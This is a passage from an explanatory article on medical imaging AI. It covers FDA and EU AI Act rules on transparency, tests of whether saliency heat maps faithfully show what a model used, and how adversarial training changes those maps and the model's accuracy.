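- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device that takes measurements from the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
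- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables them to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A program that analyses scans fails the first condition for exemption from device regulation, so it remains a medical device even if it meets the condition that users can review the basis for its output. The FDA assesses device software for safety and effectiveness, which is closer to justification by track record.

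The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. At a March industry briefing, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff stressed that the four legal conditions had not changed. The new version mainly clarifies how the FDA interprets them. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with one clinically appropriate diagnosis, provided it meets the other conditions. Software that also analyses the image to produce the findings stays under FDA oversight.

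The guidance is not binding, but in it the FDA describes what it thinks reviewing the basis of a recommendation involves. The FDA recommends that developers provide information about the software's track record, including the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that physicians can judge how well it suits their own patients. It also recommends basing advice on information whose meaning the professional can understand independently, and notes that it helps to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. Advice based on a nonrobust feature would not meet these recommendations, even if the law exempted image analysis software. Similarly, the agency does not exempt software that uses genetic data with no established relevance to a diagnosis.

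An imaging model's output can still enter exempt software indirectly. The FDA counts radiology reports as medical information, along with summaries of what a legally marketed detection program marked on a scan, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present". A second program could take such a summary as input and recommend follow-up tests. The physician might be able to review every step after the annotations without being able to tell why the detection program made them.

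The FDA is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A physician may follow bad advice, or fail to act because no advice appeared. Since people in a hurry have less time to consider other information, the FDA says that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the review condition.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies more directly to imaging software. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. This covers most diagnostic imaging software.

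Article 13 of the 2024 text requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Article 15 covers robustness and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate.

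None of these articles sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful. A developer might satisfy much of Article 13 by reporting accuracy figures and listing the scanners on which the model had failed. That information would help a physician decide when to distrust a model that relies on nonrobust features, but it would not show which features a particular prediction depends on.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. The right applies only to uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as employment, credit and the triage of emergency patients. The annex does not list diagnostic imaging in general, so most patients whose scans a model has analyzed could not invoke the right.

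The EU has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment and credit, must comply from 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI embedded in products such as medical devices. Diagnostic software counts as a product even when sold without a scanner, so the later date should apply to it. Until then, the EU's existing rules for medical devices continue to govern it.

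## Do heat maps over the scan show what the model used?

Saliency maps are the usual way to show a physician what a prediction is based on. Different formulas for computing them may highlight different parts of the same scan.

### Three ways to compute a map

Let *f(x)* be the model's score for a diagnosis, before the last step turns it into a probability. The simplest map is the plain gradient,

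$$M(x) = \nabla_x f(x),$$

which measures how steeply the score changes with each pixel. The gradient can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose the score rises by 2 per unit of one pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, then stays level at 1. At full brightness the gradient is zero, although the pixel supplied the whole score.

Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline image *u*, often a black one, and averaging the gradient on the way from there to the scan. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give the formula as

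$$M(x) = (x-u)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla_x f\big(u+\alpha(x-u)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the scan, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For the example pixel, the slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 1, so the pixel gets its full contribution. Over the whole image, the values add up to the difference in score between the scan and the baseline.

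However, a pixel with the same brightness as the baseline always gets a score of zero. A pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked around a lung, looks dark on an X-ray. With a black baseline, the darkest pixels in the pneumothorax score almost zero even if the model relies on them.

Grad-CAM uses the network's internal maps instead of the pixels. In a convolutional network, each map *A*<sup>k</sup> records where one learned pattern matched. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, set out the calculation in two steps:

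$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The weight α<sub>k</sub> is the average gradient over the *H* by *W* cells of map *k*, so it is positive if more of that pattern would raise the score. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results. ReLU then replaces negative totals with zero.

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has just two maps of two by two cells. One responds to dense tissue and the other to clear lung. The matrices *G* hold the gradients:

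$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; G^1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\; G^2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&-0.1\\-0.3&-0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are the averages of the gradients, 0.5 for dense tissue and −0.3 for clear lung. The top left cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 0 = 2.0 and the top right 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.1. The bottom cells get −0.6 and 0.5. With the negative totals set to zero, the map is

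$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average gradient. The top right cell then gets 1 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which counts as weak evidence for the disease instead of none. A physician cannot tell from the heat map which formula produced it.

Software usually rescales the heat map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If every value in the example were a hundred times smaller, the picture would look the same.

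### Where, but not which texture

Many convolutional classifiers reduce a scan of 224 by 224 pixels to final feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, or roughly 5 cm on an adult chest X-ray. The smooth colours between cells in the heat map come from interpolation, not from the network.

A Grad-CAM map can indicate that the lower left lung mattered, but not whether the network used the ragged edge of a mass there or faint grain over it, because both would highlight the same cell of the map. Plain gradients and integrated gradients give a value for every pixel, but a highlighted pixel can still belong to an edge, a texture or a scanner artifact.

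Heat maps are limited in what they can show about fragile features. A physician would hope to see a hot spot over a tumour, but it could appear whether the network used the tumour's shape or a texture inside it that people can't interpret.

### Four tests of a map

Researchers have tested saliency maps in four main ways, and only two of the tests concern faithfulness.

| Test | Question | What a good result supports |
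|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | Does the map change when the model loses what it learned? | Faithfulness, as a minimum requirement |
| Retrain the model | Do separately trained models give similar maps? | Consistency only |
| Find the lesion | Does the map overlap a radiologist's outline? | Plausibility |
| Remove the marked region | Does the prediction change as the map implies? | Faithfulness, if the removal itself does not confuse the model |

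Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The researcher replaces a deep network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back toward the image, and compares the maps from before and after. The paper illustrates the test with the model *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, whose gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights give a new map. A companion test uses a model trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods gave maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. One was guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that suppresses negative values.

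Comparing heat maps before and after retraining is a weaker check of faithfulness, because two equally accurate networks may use different features, and faithful maps should then differ. Checking whether a map overlaps a lesion is weaker still, because if the model relies on a hospital's marker, a faithful map would highlight the marker and miss the lesion.

Removal tests come in two forms, deletion and insertion. In deletion, software removes patches of the scan from hottest to coolest and records the model's confidence after each step. A good map makes the confidence fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve is small. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the hottest patches first, so a larger area is better.

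### Chest X-rays and convolutional networks

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the first three tests to eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays, using 10,675 images from a pneumothorax dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset. It treated retraining with the same network design and retraining with a different one as separate criteria. The methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients, smoothed versions of both, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, a combination of the last two, and XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but highlights whole regions.

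They measured how well each map located the disease by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a map that marks every diseased pixel and no others. For a low baseline, they used an average mask made from all the outlines in the training and validation images, which ignores the patient's scan. For a high baseline, they trained separate networks to locate the disease. They scored similarity between maps from 0 to 1.

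| Measure | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the disease: best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Finding the disease: worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Finding the disease: average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Finding the disease: network trained to locate it | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Methods that failed weight randomisation | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Similarity after retraining, same design: best and worst method | 0.643 and 0.176 | 0.836 and 0.270 |
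| Similarity after retraining, different design: best and worst method | 0.487 and 0.169 | 0.754 and 0.184 |

Every method failed at least one criterion. Only XRAI beat the average mask, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets, so the most plausible maps were among those with the least evidence of being faithful to the model. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test on both datasets but located neither disease better than the average mask did. The two smoothed methods located pneumonia better when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

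The study that introduced CheXlocalize, a public set of chest X-rays with outlines of ten findings, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set as a human benchmark. The main score was the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. A more lenient score counted a map as correct if its hottest point lay inside the reference outline.

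Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but on average it scored 24.0% lower than the radiologists on overlap and 29.4% lower on the hottest point. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% and 65.9%, and was generally larger for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM scored higher than the radiologists on overlap for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces.

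The coarse grid explains part of the gap. If a 10-by-10-pixel lesion lies inside one 32-by-32-pixel cell and the map marks the whole cell, the overlap score is 100 / 1,024, or about 0.1. But size does not explain the whole gap, and the team could not tell whether a poor score was due to the map or the model. For tubes and other devices, the model had an AUC of 0.969, yet its maps had an average overlap of only 0.163. The model may have recognised the devices from a small part of each, or from something else in the image.

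### Were the tests fair?

Arun and colleagues concede that saliency maps were not meant for outlining disease, but reply that clinical researchers already use them that way. For users who want to locate disease, they recommend a network trained for that purpose. They also concede that a chest tube outside the outline can indicate a pneumothorax, so a map that correctly highlighted the tube would score worse. The use of saliency maps to outline disease justifies the test as a warning to users, but a poor localisation score is still weak evidence that a map misrepresents what the model used.

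The randomisation test has attracted more technical criticism. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise can pass it easily. Researchers often compare maps by structural similarity, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ<sub>AB</sub> is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. Identical maps give 1. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so with variances of 0.05 and a *C* of 0.0009 the factor drops to about 0.009. A method that drew fresh noise for every model would look highly sensitive to the weights and explain nothing.

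A partly randomised network also keeps some of its old behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth background, random upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the background dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients when they blurred the marked regions and checked how the prediction changed.

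Whether a method passes a sanity check can also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images in which a known object determined the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. On X-rays, the plain gradient failed on pneumothorax but passed on pneumonia.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) replies to these objections that the test was only ever a necessary condition that even a naive method should meet. The critics accept that a map should depend on the model's weights. Under the textbook's reading, passing the test proves little, failing it calls for a closer look, and neither result is a good basis for ranking methods.

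### Transformers and models that answer questions

Grad-CAM builds its heat map from a convolutional network's feature maps, and vision transformers have no exact counterpart to these. Wall and colleagues describe six places in each transformer layer where software could take values instead, and two ways to weight them. A standard 12-layer transformer therefore allows 144 versions of Grad-CAM for one prediction. On a photograph of a dog, some versions highlighted the dog, while others highlighted the surroundings or looked almost inverted.

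Of 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work on transformers. The papers came from computer vision and open-access engineering venues, so practice in medical journals may differ. Still, readers cannot tell from the label "Grad-CAM" alone how a transformer's heat map was calculated.

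Recent studies of medical transformers rely more on removal tests. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) tested four transformers on blood cell and breast ultrasound images. They compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout, which follows the attention between patches through all the layers. They conclude that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but rollout had better (lower) deletion scores for two of the four networks on both tasks. For the Swin network, the blood cell scores were 0.82 with Grad-CAM and 0.60 with rollout. Grad-CAM's best scores came from the DINO network, which was less accurate than Swin on both tasks.

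Poolpol and colleagues found that the result also depends on what replaces the removed patches. They ran the deletion test on their breast MRI transformer with several kinds of filling, and with attention masking, which makes the network skip the removed patches. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
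|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

The black value lay far outside the range of real scans. It probably disrupted the model so much that the order of removal hardly mattered, and HiResCAM looked no better than chance. With attention masking, all three maps clearly beat a random order. These are good results for Grad-CAM and rollout, though they come from 116 test scans and a model that was right only 57% of the time.

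The maps also succeeded largely because each was specific to one diagnosis. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three possible diagnoses, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Raw attention maps are the same for every diagnosis, so they cannot show why the model chose "malignant" over "benign".

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports that random masks sometimes outperformed established heat-map methods on one measure in tests with brain MRI and chest X-rays.

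The worst results come from models that answer written questions about X-rays. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered each of 256 image patches in turn with mid-grey and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They then compared these changes with the model's attention map. The correlation was −0.098 for MedGemma-4B, a medical model, and −0.117 for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, tested on a coarser grid. On a second dataset, MedGemma's correlation was +0.061. Correlations this close to zero mean the heat map gives almost no information about which patches mattered.

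LLaVA-RAD, a model specialised in radiology, had a positive correlation of 0.137. But it gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so it hardly used the image in any way that a heat map could explain.

As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied Grad-CAM to two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, and these maps matched the radiologists' outlines modestly better than chance. One classifier, a DenseNet, had only 20.9% of its heat inside the outlines, about the same as the best figure for the question-answering models. It scored 0.690 on the insertion test, compared with 0.666 for a random order.

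Grad-CAM has remained among the better methods for classifiers since 2020, and the newest removal tests offer some support for using it as a rough guide to location. Attention maps for models that answer questions have so far failed the same kind of test.

### Why a map can change while the prediction stays the same

A prediction depends on whether the model's score is above a cut-off, while a gradient map shows how steeply that score changes as each pixel changes. These slopes can differ a lot between two nearly identical scans, even if their scores are almost the same.

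Bhusal and colleagues work this out for a model with a single layer, *f(x)* = *H(w·x)*, where *w* holds the weights and *H* is a smooth function. The gradient is *H′(w·x)w*. For a slightly different scan *x′*, the slope *H′* changes by at most the greatest curvature of *H* times the change in *w·x*, which is itself at most the length of *w* times the distance between the scans. It follows that

$$\lVert M(x')-M(x)\rVert \;\le\; \sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert .$$

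The curvature *H″* is the rate at which the slope changes. Low curvature and small weights guarantee a stable map, while high curvature allows an unstable one. The limit for integrated gradients is similar but also depends on the slope and the distance from the baseline.

In this one-layer model, every gradient map is a multiple of *w*, so its pattern stays the same and only its strength varies. For the heat to move from one place to another, the model needs at least two such parts. Take a model that predicts disease whenever this score for two pixels is above 0:

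$$f = 2 + 0.01\sin(100x_1) + 0.01\sin(100x_2)$$

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Score | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 0 | 0.0157 | 2.01 | (1, 0) |
| Second scan | 0.0157 | 0 | 2.01 | (0, 1) |

Changing each pixel by 0.0157, or 4 grey levels, moves all the heat from one pixel to the other. The score always stays between 1.98 and 2.02, so no change to these pixels could alter the prediction. The ripples in the score are tiny, but their curvature reaches 0.01 × 100² = 100. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also switch, from (0, 0.01) to (0.01, 0).

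Both gradient maps are correct, because each shows how slight changes to its own scan would affect the model's prediction. An unstable map can therefore be faithful, though a physician comparing the two maps would think the evidence had moved to a different part of the scan.

Bhusal and colleagues tested real networks on photographs and small images of clothing, not on scans. They counted only images whose prediction stayed the same as they added noise, yet the heat maps of ordinarily trained networks still changed rapidly. Adversarial training is one proposed remedy because it changes how the score responds to small differences in the image.

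Low curvature does not make a map informative either. The grain model from the 2,500-pixel example has zero curvature, so its gradient map is perfectly stable but identical for every patient.

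## Does training a model to ignore fragile features make it easier to explain?

If a heat map looks like static because the model relies on static-like patterns, a better formula for the map won't help. The developer has to change the model, usually through adversarial training.

### The inner search and the outer update

Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal numbers, θ, to lower its average loss *L*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each scan instead:

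$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

The part in brackets is a search, in small steps, for the most damaging change δ within the limit ε. The training update then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered scan. Each update needs a new search because the previous one changed the network. With ten search steps per update, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

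Suppose the model in the 2,500-pixel example multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. On average, each pixel of the grain contributes 0.04 times the size of its weight toward the correct diagnosis, but changing the pixel by 0.08 can remove twice that. Any weight on the grain therefore hurts the model in the worst case, so adversarial training drives those weights to zero. The model keeps the visible sign because it still contributes 0.72 times the size of its weight after the worst change. If changes were limited to 0.03, each pixel of the grain would still contribute 0.01 times the size of its weight, and the model would keep using the grain.

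Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced a popular variant, TRADES, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split a model's error under attack into natural error, on unaltered images, and boundary error, on images that the model classifies correctly until a permitted change reverses the answer. On the retinal scans of Mouton and colleagues, the ordinary network had a natural error of 17.1% and a boundary error of 82.9%, while the adversarially trained network had a natural error of 27.4% and a boundary error of 13.6%.

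TRADES penalises the two errors separately. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the penalty for instability, which makes the loss for one scan

$$L(x,y;\theta) + \beta\,\max_{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x)\big).$$

Here *p* is the predicted probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for steadier predictions.

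Suppose a patient has the disease. One network gives it a probability of 0.90, which drops to 0.60 after the worst change. Another gives 0.70, which drops to 0.65. The first network has the lower loss when β is 0.5 (0.26 against 0.36), but the second does when β is 6 (0.39 against 1.97). The KL term doesn't involve the true diagnosis, so it adds nothing to the loss of a network that gives the same wrong prediction before and after the change.

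### Why the maps look cleaner

Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affected the loss, only scaling and clipping the values, and were the first to notice a side effect of adversarial training. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. Large perturbations computed for these robust networks also made an image look like another class instead of a noisy copy of itself. The researchers described these experiments as exploratory.

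Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the most that a small change can do to the score *f* is approximately

$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

To resist such changes, a model must keep the sum of its absolute gradients small, which favours a few large gradients over many small ones. Suppose that disease brightens one pixel by 1 and another by 0.5, and that a linear model's score must rise by 1 in response. Weights of 1 and 0 achieve this, as do 0.8 and 0.4. The absolute weights add up to 1 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so a penalty on their sum favours using only the stronger pixel. A penalty on the squared weights would favour using both pixels, because the squares add up to 0.8, compared with 1 for the stronger pixel alone.

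Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended this reasoning beyond linear models. They proved that, as the data and the network grow and the perturbation limit shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, from the most accurate possible classifiers, the one with the lowest combination of average absolute gradient and complexity. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, two classes and a close relative of adversarial training. In experiments on much deeper networks, training with larger limits gave sparser gradients. As expected from the arithmetic, training against perturbations with a limit on their total squared size did not make gradients sparser.

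A sparse map can still highlight the wrong thing, so sparsity does not explain why the maps follow visible structure. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* A few of the possible changes to a chest X-ray produce another realistic X-ray, perhaps one with a slightly larger heart, while most just add static. Robust training penalises sensitivity to both kinds of change, but a network needs sensitivity to realistic changes to classify real images. Losing sensitivity to static harms its accuracy less, so the remaining gradient points toward realistic changes, such as a shift in the outline of the heart. The network still loses some accuracy if the static carries useful nonrobust features.

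Their experiments also show that more robustness isn't always better. They compared each network's gradients with the direction in which an image generator would change the picture to make it more typical of its class. On small photographs, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. Accuracy dropped steeply in the same range because the networks had begun to ignore realistic changes too. Developers therefore can't keep making the maps clearer by raising ε, and nobody seems to have located the peak for medical scans.

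### What six radiologists thought of the maps

The main medical evidence comes from Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks*. They trained 50-layer convolutional networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, 3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 lung CT patches. During training, the search for small image changes that would mislead the network took ten steps within a limit of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels.

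Six radiologists then independently rated gradient maps for 100 random images from each dataset. A score of 0 meant that the map's hot spots were unrelated to the disease, and 5 meant that they pointed to it unambiguously. The table gives the average scores. The last column is for dual batch normalisation, a modified form of adversarial training.

| Scans | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation |
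|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

These improvements are large, but the starting scores were very low. On the rating scale, 2 means a "doubtful" correlation and 3 means a definite but partial one. The best maps averaged between the two.

Han and colleagues trained two more networks on X-rays with random noise to check whether any extra variety in the training images would have helped as much as adversarial training. One radiologist scored these networks' maps 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training, so the choice of perturbation matters.

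The ratings measure plausibility, so the ordinary network's noisy map may have been just as faithful if that network used noisy patterns. On knee MRI, the maps from plain adversarial training often highlighted fluid in the joint, which accompanies many injuries, instead of the torn ligament. If the network did use the fluid, those maps were faithful, even though they deserved their low ratings.

The maps also show gradients of the loss, which depends on the true diagnosis as well as the network's output. Software in a clinic would have to use the predicted diagnosis instead, and the map might look different if that prediction were wrong.

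### Which half of the network does the map explain?

Batch normalisation, a step in many networks, rescales each internal feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Perturbed scans can have different averages from ordinary ones, so a single set of averages may not suit either. Dual batch normalisation keeps one set for ordinary scans and another for perturbed scans, and uses the same weights for both everywhere else in the network.

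The choice of branch can change both the prediction and the map. Suppose a feature averages 2 on ordinary scans and 5 on perturbed ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a new scan has a value of 4, the ordinary branch normalizes it to +2 and the adversarial branch to −1. If the next step replaces negative values with zero, the feature counts as evidence in the ordinary branch but disappears from both the prediction and the gradient map in the adversarial branch.

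Han and colleagues don't say in the article which branch made the maps. They credit the ordinary branch with preserving accuracy, so the predictions probably came from that branch. They also compared how information changes from layer to layer. By that measure, the ordinary branch resembled an ordinarily trained network, while the adversarial branch resembled a network given plain adversarial training.

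If the maps came from the adversarial branch, radiologists were rating explanations of a calculation that did not produce the predictions. If they came from the ordinary branch, the maps and predictions come from the same calculation, but that branch may still rely on fragile features. Publishing each branch's predictions and maps for the same scans, and attacking the ordinary branch directly, would settle both questions.

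The MRI result depends on the answer, because nearly all the improvement there came from adding the second branch. Plain adversarial training has only one branch, so the answer doesn't affect its improvement on X-ray and CT.

### Robustness borrowed from photographs

*Secure Diagnostics* (Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues, 2025), a study of bone fractures, compared maps with surgeons' markings instead of asking for ratings. It took five robust networks and one ordinary one, all trained on everyday photographs, and then trained only the last layer of each on 9,246 X-rays with and without fractures. Two orthopaedic surgeons marked the important regions on 69 fracture images.

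The last two columns of the table show the share of the points the surgeons marked that fell within the hottest 5% and 15% of the gradient map. Random maps would score about 5% and 15%.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack (4/255) | Points in hottest 5% | Points in hottest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 31.7% | 62.7% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 26.0% | 59.1% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
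| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 17.5% | 40.5% |
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 0% | 10.4% | 25.8% |

Every robust network did better than the ordinary one, but among the robust networks, the ranking by robustness only loosely matched the ranking by overlap. The networks also differ in design, so robustness may not be the only cause of the difference. Since the frozen layers learned their features from photographs, the maps may simply follow strong edges, which on these X-rays include the outlines of bones and the fracture.

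The accuracy figures may also be unreliable. About half of the 506 test images show fractures, but only 69 different fracture images remained after Najafi and colleagues removed rotated and duplicate copies.

### Steadier maps, except by one measure

Bhusal and colleagues found that, on photographs and small images of clothing, adversarial training made maps sparser and steadier when they added noise to the image. But it worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the model's output. The table gives this measure for gradient maps, and lower values are better.

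| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations can fluctuate while the prediction barely changes. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the measure divides the change in the explanation map by the change in the output. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 0.6 and its output by 0.3, for a ratio of 2. If it changes a robust network's map by 0.3 and its output by 0.1, the ratio is 3, although a physician would see a steadier map.

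Their remedy is to blur the network's internal maps slightly during adversarial training. For a stack of internal maps *A*, the added block computes

$$A + \text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big),$$

where *G*<sub>σ</sub> blurs each map and the 1×1 convolution mixes the blurred maps using learned weights. Adding the result to *A* preserves the original detail. As the table shows, the blur recovered part of the lost stability, though hardly any on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette it also lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 66.6%.

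Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated how much each map made them trust the classification, and the average scores out of 5 were 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 for adversarial training with smoothing. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed version easiest to understand. Some described the maps from adversarial training alone as sharper but incomplete.

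Trust rose far more clearly than faithfulness did. The researchers also ran a removal test, in which higher scores mean more faithful maps. When adversarial training replaced ordinary training, the score for gradient maps fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on clothing images and rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, the two collections used in the trust study. Integrated gradients improved more on CIFAR-10, from 0.42 to 0.49. If physicians respond as the students did, a cleaner map could raise their confidence without giving them much more information about the model.

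### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Mouton and colleagues' robust networks lost 2 to 12 percentage points on normal scans, while Han and colleagues found no significant loss with dual batch normalisation. But the CheXpert test set had only 202 scans, and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. For a finding present in 60 of the 202 patients, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.03. Two networks tested on the same patients share some of that error, but a real loss of several hundredths could still go undetected.

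A test on 22,433 X-rays from another institution is more informative. In that test, the network with dual batch normalisation performed about as well as the ordinary one overall, but slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue.

Han and colleagues attribute the small loss partly to the amount of data. Plain adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the small MRI and CT collections and lowered it less on the large X-ray collection. But for three X-ray findings, the AUC was about the same with 19,103 images as with all 191,027, so more data alone did not close the gap. Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite, with adversarial training helping most when there were few images and reducing accuracy once the training set was large. They argue that a loss can persist even with unlimited data if the fragile features contain information that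 the robust ones lack.

The effect of resolution is harder to judge because neither medical study varied it separately. Han and colleagues' X-rays had 64 times as many pixels as Mouton and colleagues' images, but Han and colleagues also used a limit about a third as large, which should reduce the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Neither larger images nor a small limit guarantees a small loss, however. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet, from 96.3% to 70.8% at a limit of only 1/255.

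The training method is the most likely explanation, because dual batch normalisation removed the loss of accuracy in Han and colleagues' experiments. But that method could make the model's predictions harder to explain. In the 2,500-pixel example, an ordinary branch could use the grain and be right in 98.8% of patients, while an adversarial branch used only the visible sign and was right in 90%. Reporting the ordinary branch's accuracy alongside the adversarial branch's map would wrongly suggest that one branch had both.

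### Why shortcuts survive

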